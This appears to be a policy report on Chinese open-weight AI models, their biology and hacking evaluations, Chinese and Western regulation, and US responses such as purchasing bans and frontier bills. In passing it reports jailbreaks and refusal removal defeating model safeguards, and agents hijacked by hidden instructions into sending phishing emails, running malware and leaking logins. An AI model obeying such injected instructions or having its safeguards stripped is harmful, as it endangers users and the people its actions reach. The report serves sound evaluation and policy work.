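CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions in its July assessment. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the comparison. As with the malicious cyber requests, public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

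CAISI's test measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would count against the model as much as a useful one. CAISI also did not measure how much of the information was available in textbooks or through a search engine. The result shows that Z.ai did less than American labs to make its model refuse, but not that the model is dangerous.

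Refusals matter more when a model is capable, and GLM-5.2 is closer to the American models in science than in hacking. On a test of difficult science problems that includes biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent, a difference within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5's score was almost twice GLM-5.2's. In biology, the main difference between an open-weight model and an American one may therefore be how often it refuses to answer. But the science test uses exam questions with short answers, which don't test whether a model can guide someone through an experiment.

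The most direct evidence on whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. Random assignment should have made the groups similar in other ways, so the trial is better evidence than any set of exam questions.

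The trial doesn't rule out a modest effect. Suppose half the participants had AI help and 10 percent of the others completed the tasks. The completion rate with AI help would have had to be about 27 percent for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The trial could easily have missed an increase from 10 to 15 percent.

The result also becomes less informative about newer models with each release. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 is about level with GPT-5.2, which came out several months after the models in the trial. Better models could give more accurate instructions or more reliably work out why an experiment had failed. Some of the obstacles that novices faced in 2025 should remain, because a model can't give a beginner manual skill or access to restricted materials. Measuring how much the improvement matters would take a new trial with current models.

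Trained biologists might also misuse a model, and they could benefit more from its knowledge than novices would. They already have the practical skills and might need help with only one unfamiliar step. The trial wasn't designed to measure this benefit.

The evidence on biology justifies concern about weak refusals, but it does not show that Chinese open-weight models have already made biological weapons easier to build. Caution before release is still reasonable because a serious biological attack could do far more damage than most cyberattacks and researchers have measured so little of the risk. In cybersecurity, by contrast, several tests have directly shown the models' abilities.

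## How Chinese regulators and labs handle release risks

China's binding AI rules mostly cover public services inside the country and focus on political and other unlawful content. No rule in force seems to require a lab to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, so the labs have chosen their own precautions. In the second half of 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, and Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese government could demand much more, but so far it has prioritized controlling content and competing with the United States.

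### What the law requires of a public service

The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, issued in July 2023 by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and six other government bodies. They apply to companies that offer a chatbot or similar service to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion, as most chatbots could, the company must assess the service's security and file details with the CAC.

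TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out a content test for these services in 2024. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of harmless questions, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

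With a pass mark of 90 percent, a model can pass while giving 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions. That may be tolerable for biased remarks, but one useful answer might be enough for someone building a weapon, and the 31 risks don't include help with weapons or hacking. China's first national standards on AI security kept the focus on current harms instead of emerging frontier risks, according to issue 21 of *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

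Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content with visible marks and hidden data in the file. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 with a new clause on AI, which *AI Safety in China #23* treats as a sign of continued policy attention. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring, but it gives developers no new duties.

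### Whether the rules cover a download

The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Uploading weights to Hugging Face therefore doesn't trigger a filing, and a foreign company can host the model for foreign customers without asking the CAC. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on the same weights must comply. Labels on AI-generated content also depend on the service running the model, because anyone running a private copy can leave them out.

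The rules still affect downloaded models indirectly, because the political refusals that Chinese labs train into models for their own public services can remain in the published weights. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe answers. Yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build cyberattacks, a subject the content test doesn't cover.

The export controls that two ministries proposed in October 2026 would apply more directly to weights going abroad. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that, besides the limits on large models, the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the proposal alongside Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which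 anyone could already download.

It isn't clear how officials would apply these categories to a general model. GLM-5.3 can write attacks and find flaws, but it can also write ordinary software. A broad reading of the ban could stop almost every strong coding model from leaving China, while a narrow one would cover only programs built for hacking.

| Rule | Main effect | Does it cover publishing weights? |
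|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Filing and content tests for public services in mainland China | No |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, AI clause (2026) | State support for research and risk monitoring | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, updated yearly) | Advice on risks and precautions | Yes, but it isn't binding |
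| Export catalogue (draft, October 2026) | Bans, restrictions and registration | Yes, for transfers abroad |

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and released version 2.0 on September 15, 2025. Version 2.0 kept the original structure but refined the list of risks and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

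Version 2.0 also has much more on open models, because Chinese developers were releasing so many of them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The two main dangers the framework lists are that flaws in a base model can spread to everything developers build on it, and that criminals can more easily train a malicious version. It also covers catastrophic misuse, such as terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

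The 2024 version had already advised developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. O'Brien and colleagues later tested that approach for biology.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, with no penalty for ignoring it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a way for the CAC to keep its influence through yearly updates by TC260. A lab might follow the advice to stay on good terms with its regulator, or because it expects a binding standard later. *AI Safety in China #21* reported no rush to pass a general AI law.

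Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that TC260 issued version 3.0 of the framework in September 2026, and that the regulator warned the same month about AI's use in biology and about people losing control of AI systems. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that regulators may next treat riskier open models more strictly. A tiered system could exempt small models and still require tests of models like GLM-5.3.

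### What the labs have promised and published

Seventeen Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China, China Daily reports. The companies renewed and slightly expanded the commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

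Some labs, including Z.ai, had also signed international commitments in Seoul in 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework explaining how they would measure severe risks and when those risks would be too high to continue. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept this promise, though companies elsewhere had also been inconsistent in keeping it.

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute rather than a commercial lab, published a risk framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with results from tests for dangerous abilities. In 2026, Z.ai helped Concordia write guidelines for open-weight developers. This is a good sign, but it doesn't commit Z.ai to withholding a model that fails a safety test.

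Z.ai has disclosed little about its models' safeguards. It published no safeguard test results for GLM-5.2, and CAISI finished its assessment of that model on July 8, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. The download page for GLM-5.3 lists scores on three tests of finding or exploiting software flaws, but no refusal rates or safeguard test results.

State researchers have found similar weaknesses across the industry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested coding models in 2025 and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute invited companies to register for a new round of safety assessments in 2026. Participation is voluntary, so a lab worried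 about its results can opt out.

Concordia AI, which runs its own monitor of leading models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These findings are compatible, because a model with better refusals can still be more dangerous if its abilities have grown faster.

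### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and promised a staged release, with selected security partners evaluating the model first in controlled settings, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in customers' code.

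Yicai reports that Z.ai had already been searching real software for flaws since GLM-5.2 with more than ten security teams, including ones from Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the trained refusals come with the download, and Anthropic's researchers bypassed them easily. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people used or modified the published model.

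Z.ai released the weights on August 28, two weeks after the announcement. Gabriel Wagner, a governance researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying its weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. He took the delay as evidence that Chinese practices were becoming more sophisticated. Concordia has worked with Z.ai, so it isn't disinterested, but there probably was no earlier case, since a competitor with one would have had good reason to mention it.

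The delay may not have achieved much. Z.ai stated the length of the wait before its partners had finished testing, which suggests it had already decided to publish and was using the tests to improve the safeguards. Two weeks was almost certainly too short for maintainers to fix most of the flaws Z.ai and its partners had found.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's "temporary guardrails" with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The security review in Z.ai's licence applies only to very large companies that want to sell access to the model, few of which are likely to be attackers.

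The delay may also have helped Z.ai commercially, because no other host could compete with it until the weights came out. Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3's weights for almost as long without citing safety. It isn't clear how much Z.ai could earn during the delay. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* describes a limited release to trusted partners, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and API prices. Z.ai may have sold ordinary use of the model while reserving its most sensitive functions for verified users. It also published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while still withholding the flagship's.

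Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on August 17 by warning that open-weight models with advanced hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing model, but Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, also described GLM-5.3 as a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking abilities. If Lambert is right, a short delay can only change when attackers get them.

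Even so, the delay set a useful precedent. Z.ai publicly conceded that some weights need testing before release, so its customers and regulators can ask why if the next model gets less testing.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and cyber tasks from its reinforcement learning, while keeping its general coding skills. This could limit misuse after release more than refusals do, because restoring a missing skill takes much more work than removing a refusal.

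The method has limits because a strong coding model might still develop some of the missing skill. To show that its restrictions work, Moonshot would need outside tests of both the original model and fine-tuned versions.

Moonshot says it doesn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, this aim would still allow it to publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed one, even if no existing open-weight model came close.

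Moonshot announced the curbs on October 24, eight days after the ministries published their draft export rules. The draft is unlikely to be the only reason for the curbs, because a lab has to choose its training data well before launch. But the commerce ministry had been talking to Chinese companies about limits on advanced models since mid-2026, and Moonshot obviously stood to benefit from making its model easy to approve.

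### How the state could demand tests

The Chinese government could make safety tests a condition of its support. A city could ask for test results before giving a lab computing vouchers, and a state-owned telecoms operator could do the same before renting out chips. State funds could ask for tests as shareholders. Their stakes are small, about 5 percent of DeepSeek across both funding rounds, so they would have more influence over a company that needed new money than over one with plenty of cash.

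Legal powers give the government more leverage than shares do. If the draft export rules take effect, a ministry could refuse to register a model until its developer submitted test results, even if the developer was a private lab that had never taken public money. The authorities have shown they can act quickly on a safety problem. When the open-source agent program OpenClaw became popular, the national emergency response team issued a warning that people forwarded over 100,000 times on WeChat, then wrote guidance for users, developers and cloud providers, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The AI Industry Alliance focused on cloud companies, which are easier to supervise than individual users.

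Some evidence suggests that Beijing would use its leverage for safety. The draft export rules cite the danger of AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. Xi Jinping said during a visit to Washington in September that AI "must be kept under human control" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A commentary in Lawfare predicts that a government so concerned with order won't long tolerate powerful open models with removable safeguards.

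Beijing's actions so far suggest other priorities. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster infers that officials didn't see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi urged the World AI Conference to "encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI in the same speech, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). When American AI leaders called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", Lee writes.

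The July talks on restricting foreign access also seem to have been mainly about protecting Chinese technology. Officials considered making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law and restricting the funding of start-ups, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Neither step would do much to stop misuse. According to OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips*, foreign customers could have kept using Chinese models online but could not have downloaded their weights. Online-only access would suit either preventing misuse or protecting technology, because the provider can block attackers and competitors can't get the weights.

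HRIC (2026), a human rights group, describes broad political and ideological limits on generative AI in China. But officials have relaxed even these limits when they threatened to slow the industry. An early draft rule would have required all training data to reflect "core socialist values", which would have set Chinese companies back by months. Officials didn't put it into effect, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. If the government gave way on political content, it would probably hesitate to impose long safety delays while Chinese labs were trying to catch up with American ones.

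The state may also benefit from models that find software flaws. Yicai reports that Z.ai and its partners had been submitting the flaws they found to national databases, including CNNVD, which is run by a centre under China's Ministry of State Security. Reporting a flaw there can start the repair process, but it can also alert an intelligence service before the software's maker has fixed it. Beijing therefore has a reason to want such models available in China even if it restricts their export.

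Compulsory testing would need a body to run it. China launched a self-described counterpart to the British and American safety institutes in February 2025, according to a June 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, and CAICT already has some testing experience. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that responsibility for AI is spread across the CAC, several ministries, the security services and the military. An agency that wanted a long delay might have to overcome objections from another that wanted faster growth.

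If Beijing does require tests, it is likely to require them for hacking before biology. Foreign attackers could use a Chinese model against China's own networks, and the draft export rules already name malware. China's 2025 white paper on arms control mentioned the risk of AI helping people misuse chemicals, but didn't address AI-assisted biological weapons.

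## What other governments can do

Other governments can't recall weights that a Chinese lab has published, and most of their rules have little effect on the lab. They have more power over companies in their own countries that host, buy or build on the models. They can also prepare for misuse by testing new models quickly and fixing software faster, which helps regardless of who made the model. Rules for American labs still matter, because the most dangerous abilities have so far appeared first in closed American models.

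| Measure | Whom it reaches | Main cost | Effect on weights already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Developers with business in the country | Testing and paperwork | Almost none |
| Purchasing bans | Public agencies and their contractors | Dearer or weaker software | Stop some people using them |
| American open models | Companies that want an alternative | Public money, and more strong models in circulation | Give users a reason to switch |
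| Penalties for distillation | Labs that need American customers, chips or investors | Disputes over proof | None |
| Approval before release | Mostly American labs | Delay | None |
| Patching and early testing | Everyone who uses the software | Money and skilled staff | Reduce the harm they can do |
| Agreement with China | Chinese labs, through Beijing | Concessions elsewhere | None |

### Compute thresholds

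Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra precautions. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a "systemic risk" by default if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

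Training DeepSeek's V3 took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. The table's figures for newer models come from the same formula, with an assumed 30 trillion training tokens for GLM-5.3 and the earlier guesses for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Estimated operations | Over the EU's 10^25? | Over California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
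| GLM-5.3, pre-training | 7.2 × 10^24 | Unclear | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, pre-training | 9.7 × 10^24 | Very probably, with post-training | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, pre-training | 1.1–2.8 × 10^25 | Probably | Probably not |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Probably | No |

Both laws also count the compute used in post-training. V4 Pro's pre-training alone came within 3 percent of the EU's threshold, so with post-training the model almost certainly exceeds it. GLM-5.3 would exceed it only if post-training used another 39 percent of the compute used in pre-training. That is possible, given how much Z.ai relied on post-training, but nobody outside the company can tell.

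GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking when CAISI tested it, yet it may be below both thresholds. Compute is easy to define and a developer knows it before training starts, but it is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 15 months. California's threshold even excludes most of the Claude models of 2026, some of which advanced the frontier.

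The EU can partly address this because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using evidence such as its test results and the number of businesses that use it. In California, the legislature would have to change the threshold. Even then, the duty to publish a risk plan would not have applied to Z.ai or MiniMax, which each had 2025 revenue far below the $500 million cutoff, though Alibaba is easily large enough.

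### Whether the EU can enforce its rules on a Chinese lab

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading weights to a public download site counts as putting a model on the market. Developers of free and open models have fewer duties. For example, they don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or appoint a representative in the EU. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, so open release doesn't excuse DeepSeek from testing V4 Pro.

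The guidelines also don't treat a model as free and open if large users need a separate commercial licence. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 include such a requirement, so the model wouldn't qualify for the exemptions even if it were small, while DeepSeek's MIT licence meets the condition.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, the maximum is €15 million, roughly a sixth of its 2025 revenue. But collecting a fine is difficult if the company has no offices or bank accounts in Europe. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model. This would take down the official download page, but existing copies would still work.

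A lab might respond as DeepSeek did in January 2025, when Italy's data protection authority questioned it about its chatbot. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights.

A lab can also try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe in its licence, as Tencent has done for some of its Hunyuan models. Under the guidelines, responsibility then passes to any company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU. European regulators can hold that company to account, but it would have to answer for training it had no part in, so many companies would pick another model.

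Most of these rules don't apply to companies that only adapt a model. The guidelines treat such a company as the model's new developer if it uses more than about a third of the compute that went into the original. For V4 Pro, that threshold would be about as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V3, but removing a model's refusals takes only a tiny fraction of that amount.

The Act will probably work best on companies that want European business customers, such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe. A lab that mostly gives its weights away has less business there to lose.

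### How three American companies use Chinese models

The United States has no comparable federal law, and the chairmen of two House committees have instead focused on companies that use Chinese models. They first wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, in April 2026, and added DoorDash in July. They chose Airbnb mainly because its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

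The committees published their findings on November 20. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, describes them. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and running costs. That threshold is low for a company of its size, since spending the minimum on all 25 would total only $125,000. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so this use would not have appeared in sales figures.

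Anysphere's case was different because its customers didn't know that Composer 2, the company's flagship model, was built on a base model from Moonshot. Anysphere sold it under its own name, and its origin became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post summarising the report's first 20 pages, found no allegation in those pages that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken the law. In a July letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more room to customise.

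Their report also explains why American alternatives were scarce. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

### How well the tests support the alleged risks

Hijacked agents are the best-documented danger. An assistant like Airbnb's reads messages from strangers, any of which could contain hidden instructions. In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as agents on American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June report for the think tank CNAS, repeats the figure as evidence of an immediate threat.

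By then the number was nine months old and covered only one company's models. In CAISI's July 2026 test, GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 publicly known attacks, though tailored attacks worked on it more often than on American models. The weakness is real, but it seems to be shrinking and to vary a lot between developers. The risk also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An assistant that can only draft a reply is much less risky than one that can issue refunds.

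There is also good evidence that Chinese models give slanted answers. In the same 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as American models. Remler writes that ideological alignment with the Communist Party is deepening with each new model, and attributes this to Chinese rules on AI content. Slanted answers matter a great deal in a search engine or a school, but very little in software that summarises repair complaints.

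Slanted training could have less obvious effects. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. The American security company CrowdStrike published a test of this kind in November 2025. DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19 percent of ordinary cases and about 27 percent when the request said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't conclude that anyone had planned this, and it may be a side effect of training the model to treat such topics as bad. An ordinary American company would rarely trigger the problem, but the result shows that routine tests of coding skill can miss such faults.

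The evidence for dependence is weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

Companies that run the model themselves face less risk of sending customers' data to China. According to IANS, the committees accept that hosting the model in the United States substantially reduces this risk.

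The committees also found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek's technology, and a separate military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a closed network. The tender and the project show that the Chinese military finds the models useful, as it might find any good free software. Some American companies use models from the same families. The military's use doesn't make Airbnb's copy more dangerous, and the military would still have the models if Americans refused to use them.

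### Purchasing bans and the case against them

The report makes 12 recommendations. The strictest would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. The report also recommends creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and a common standard for recording where a model came from.

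Narrower bans already exist. Texas and Australia barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025, and the US defence authorisation law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. Because a purchasing ban regulates the buyer, it applies even to weights that are already public, unlike most of the alternatives.

A federal ban would reach well beyond government offices. A contractor whose programmers used Cursor with Composer 2 could have broken such a ban without knowing that Moonshot was involved. The bill of materials would therefore have to come before the ban or with it. It is also the cheapest of the committees' ideas, and it would be useful even without a ban because buyers could then check a model's test results. But it relies on honest suppliers, since a company can rename a model and train it further, and an outsider may not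 notice.

Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who call the investigation politically driven and warn that restrictions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the point about cost is fair. The effect would depend on what a company uses AI for. If an American model cost Airbnb one cent more per exchange, its assistant would cost about $292,000 more a year, which Airbnb could easily afford. A start-up whose coding agents process billions of tokens could find higher prices much harder to afford.

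A broad ban on private use would have other drawbacks. It would stop defenders from using Chinese models, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, but attackers would ignore it. Researchers need the weights to find out what the models can do. Companies in other countries would keep using cheap Chinese models to compete with American companies.

In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, as saying that firms will always put a lower initial cost ahead of security. That is a good argument for rules on critical infrastructure, where a failure would hurt people who had no say in the choice, but a weaker one for restricting low-risk uses such as DoorDash sorting menus with Qwen.

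A limited ban seems justified for sensitive government systems and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, requiring companies to disclose and test their models would deal with most of the documented risks at a lower cost than a ban.

### Building an American alternative

A good American open-weight model would make many of these restrictions unnecessary. In an analysis for the think tank CSIS, *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that America's reliance on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. The committees want a national initiative to develop open models, and The Star reported that a bill to promote American ones advanced in Congress in September.

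Training such a model needn't be expensive. If V4 Pro's final training run cost about $31 million, the $5 billion Congress provided to replace Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment would pay for about 160 such runs. Research and failed experiments would add a lot to the cost, but American companies have already done much of that work, and OpenAI, Nvidia and Thinking Machines have published weights.

The business model is the harder problem, because an American lab that publishes its best model lets other companies sell access to it for less. Chinese labs face the same competition, but the American lab also has a profitable closed business to protect. A government could use public money to make up for some of the lost sales, and could also promise to buy services from whichever company maintains the model.

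An American alternative would do nothing to control misuse. Attackers can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, so a stronger American one would add to the supply of dangerous tools. The sensible target is a model good enough for work like Airbnb's and DoorDash's, but with less hacking ability than the best Chinese open models already have.

The bill's prospects were uncertain when it advanced. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached a full House vote.

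### Penalties for distillation

The committees also want to penalize Chinese labs that use fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of American models, as the September advisory accuses six labs of doing. The available penalties include sanctions, lawsuits and export restrictions, but they would work only on companies that need something from the United States. Alibaba could lose a good deal because its shares are listed in New York, while DeepSeek raises its money in China.

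Z.ai offers a rough test of penalties on developers, because the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025. The listing doesn't forbid Americans to download Z.ai's models, and it didn't stop the company from raising billions of dollars and publishing GLM-5.3, though Z.ai might have progressed faster without it.

Copying is also hard to prove. Kratsios presented no evidence when he accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5, and a penalty based on secret evidence will look like protectionism to other countries. A law against using a model built on stolen outputs would be even harder to apply, because nobody can measure from the weights how much came from Claude.

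The committees also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs. For comparison, Z.ai and MiniMax together spent about $613 million on all their research in the first half of 2026. If the $500 million figure is right, large companies such as Alibaba must be buying much of the data, and lawful sales may help Chinese labs at least as much as distillation does. Washington could restrict these sales fairly easily, because the sellers are American. Chinese labs would then have to hire more experts at home, which would probably slow them down.

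### The frontier bills in Congress

Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared on December 4. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
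| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, liability and limits on the growth of capabilities |

These duties fall on developers, so the bills would be hard to enforce against a foreign lab. The government can't place evaluators in DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou. An injured American could sue Z.ai under the SAFE AI Act's liability rules, but would struggle to collect damages. If the government refused to approve a Chinese model, the lab could publish the weights anyway.

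A blocking order could still have some effect if Congress extended it to American cloud companies and download sites. Most users of the largest models rent access from a host, and hosts in the United States must obey American law. The order would make a dangerous model less convenient to use and give the government a way to require checks on customers. But a determined group with its own hardware could download the files from a site abroad, and small models that fit on one computer would be almost impossible to police.

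Remler proposes a milder version, in which the Commerce Department would set good practices for testing the security of models that cloud companies host for untrusted developers. This would help ordinary customers, who rarely have the skill to test a model themselves.

None of the three bills would become law quickly. Only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, and it has just one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, unlike an earlier Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

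### Preparing for the next model

Governments can do more to limit the harm from open-weight models than to stop people downloading them. When a closed American model gains a dangerous skill, governments can help hospitals, utilities and software maintainers prepare in the months before an open-weight model catches up. Anthropic gave partners early access to Mythos Preview. A government could widen this kind of access to include public services that a company has little commercial reason to pick, and pay for the staff those services would need.

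Money would also speed up patching. In early November, about 4,460 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source projects had no known fix. If each took a paid programmer three days at $800 a day, fixing them all would cost about $11 million. Both the time and the daily rate are assumptions, and some fixes would take far longer, but even $110 million is a small sum for a government. The government would still need people to install the patches, and a legal deadline for critical systems might help more than another warning.

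With faster testing, everyone would know sooner how urgent the work is. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. Remler wants such assessments within 72 hours, and complained in June that the Commerce Department had published only three on Chinese models, all weeks or months after release. Japan's AI Safety Institute found with ExploitBench that the tests can be cheap.

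Three days may be too short, though. The Japanese institute had to change its test settings to correct a misleadingly low first score for GLM-5.3, and an agency in a hurry could have told the public that the model was harmless. It would be better to issue a brief provisional warning within days and a full assessment a few weeks later. Labs could help by sharing a model before publishing it. Z.ai's two-week delay would have been long enough for a first government test, and CAISI or UK AISI could ask for such access without a new law.

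Remler also suggests monthly meetings with allies, classified testing by the Department of Energy, and security alerts from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Sharing results with allies seems especially useful because several agencies are now repeating much the same work.

### What the talks with China have produced

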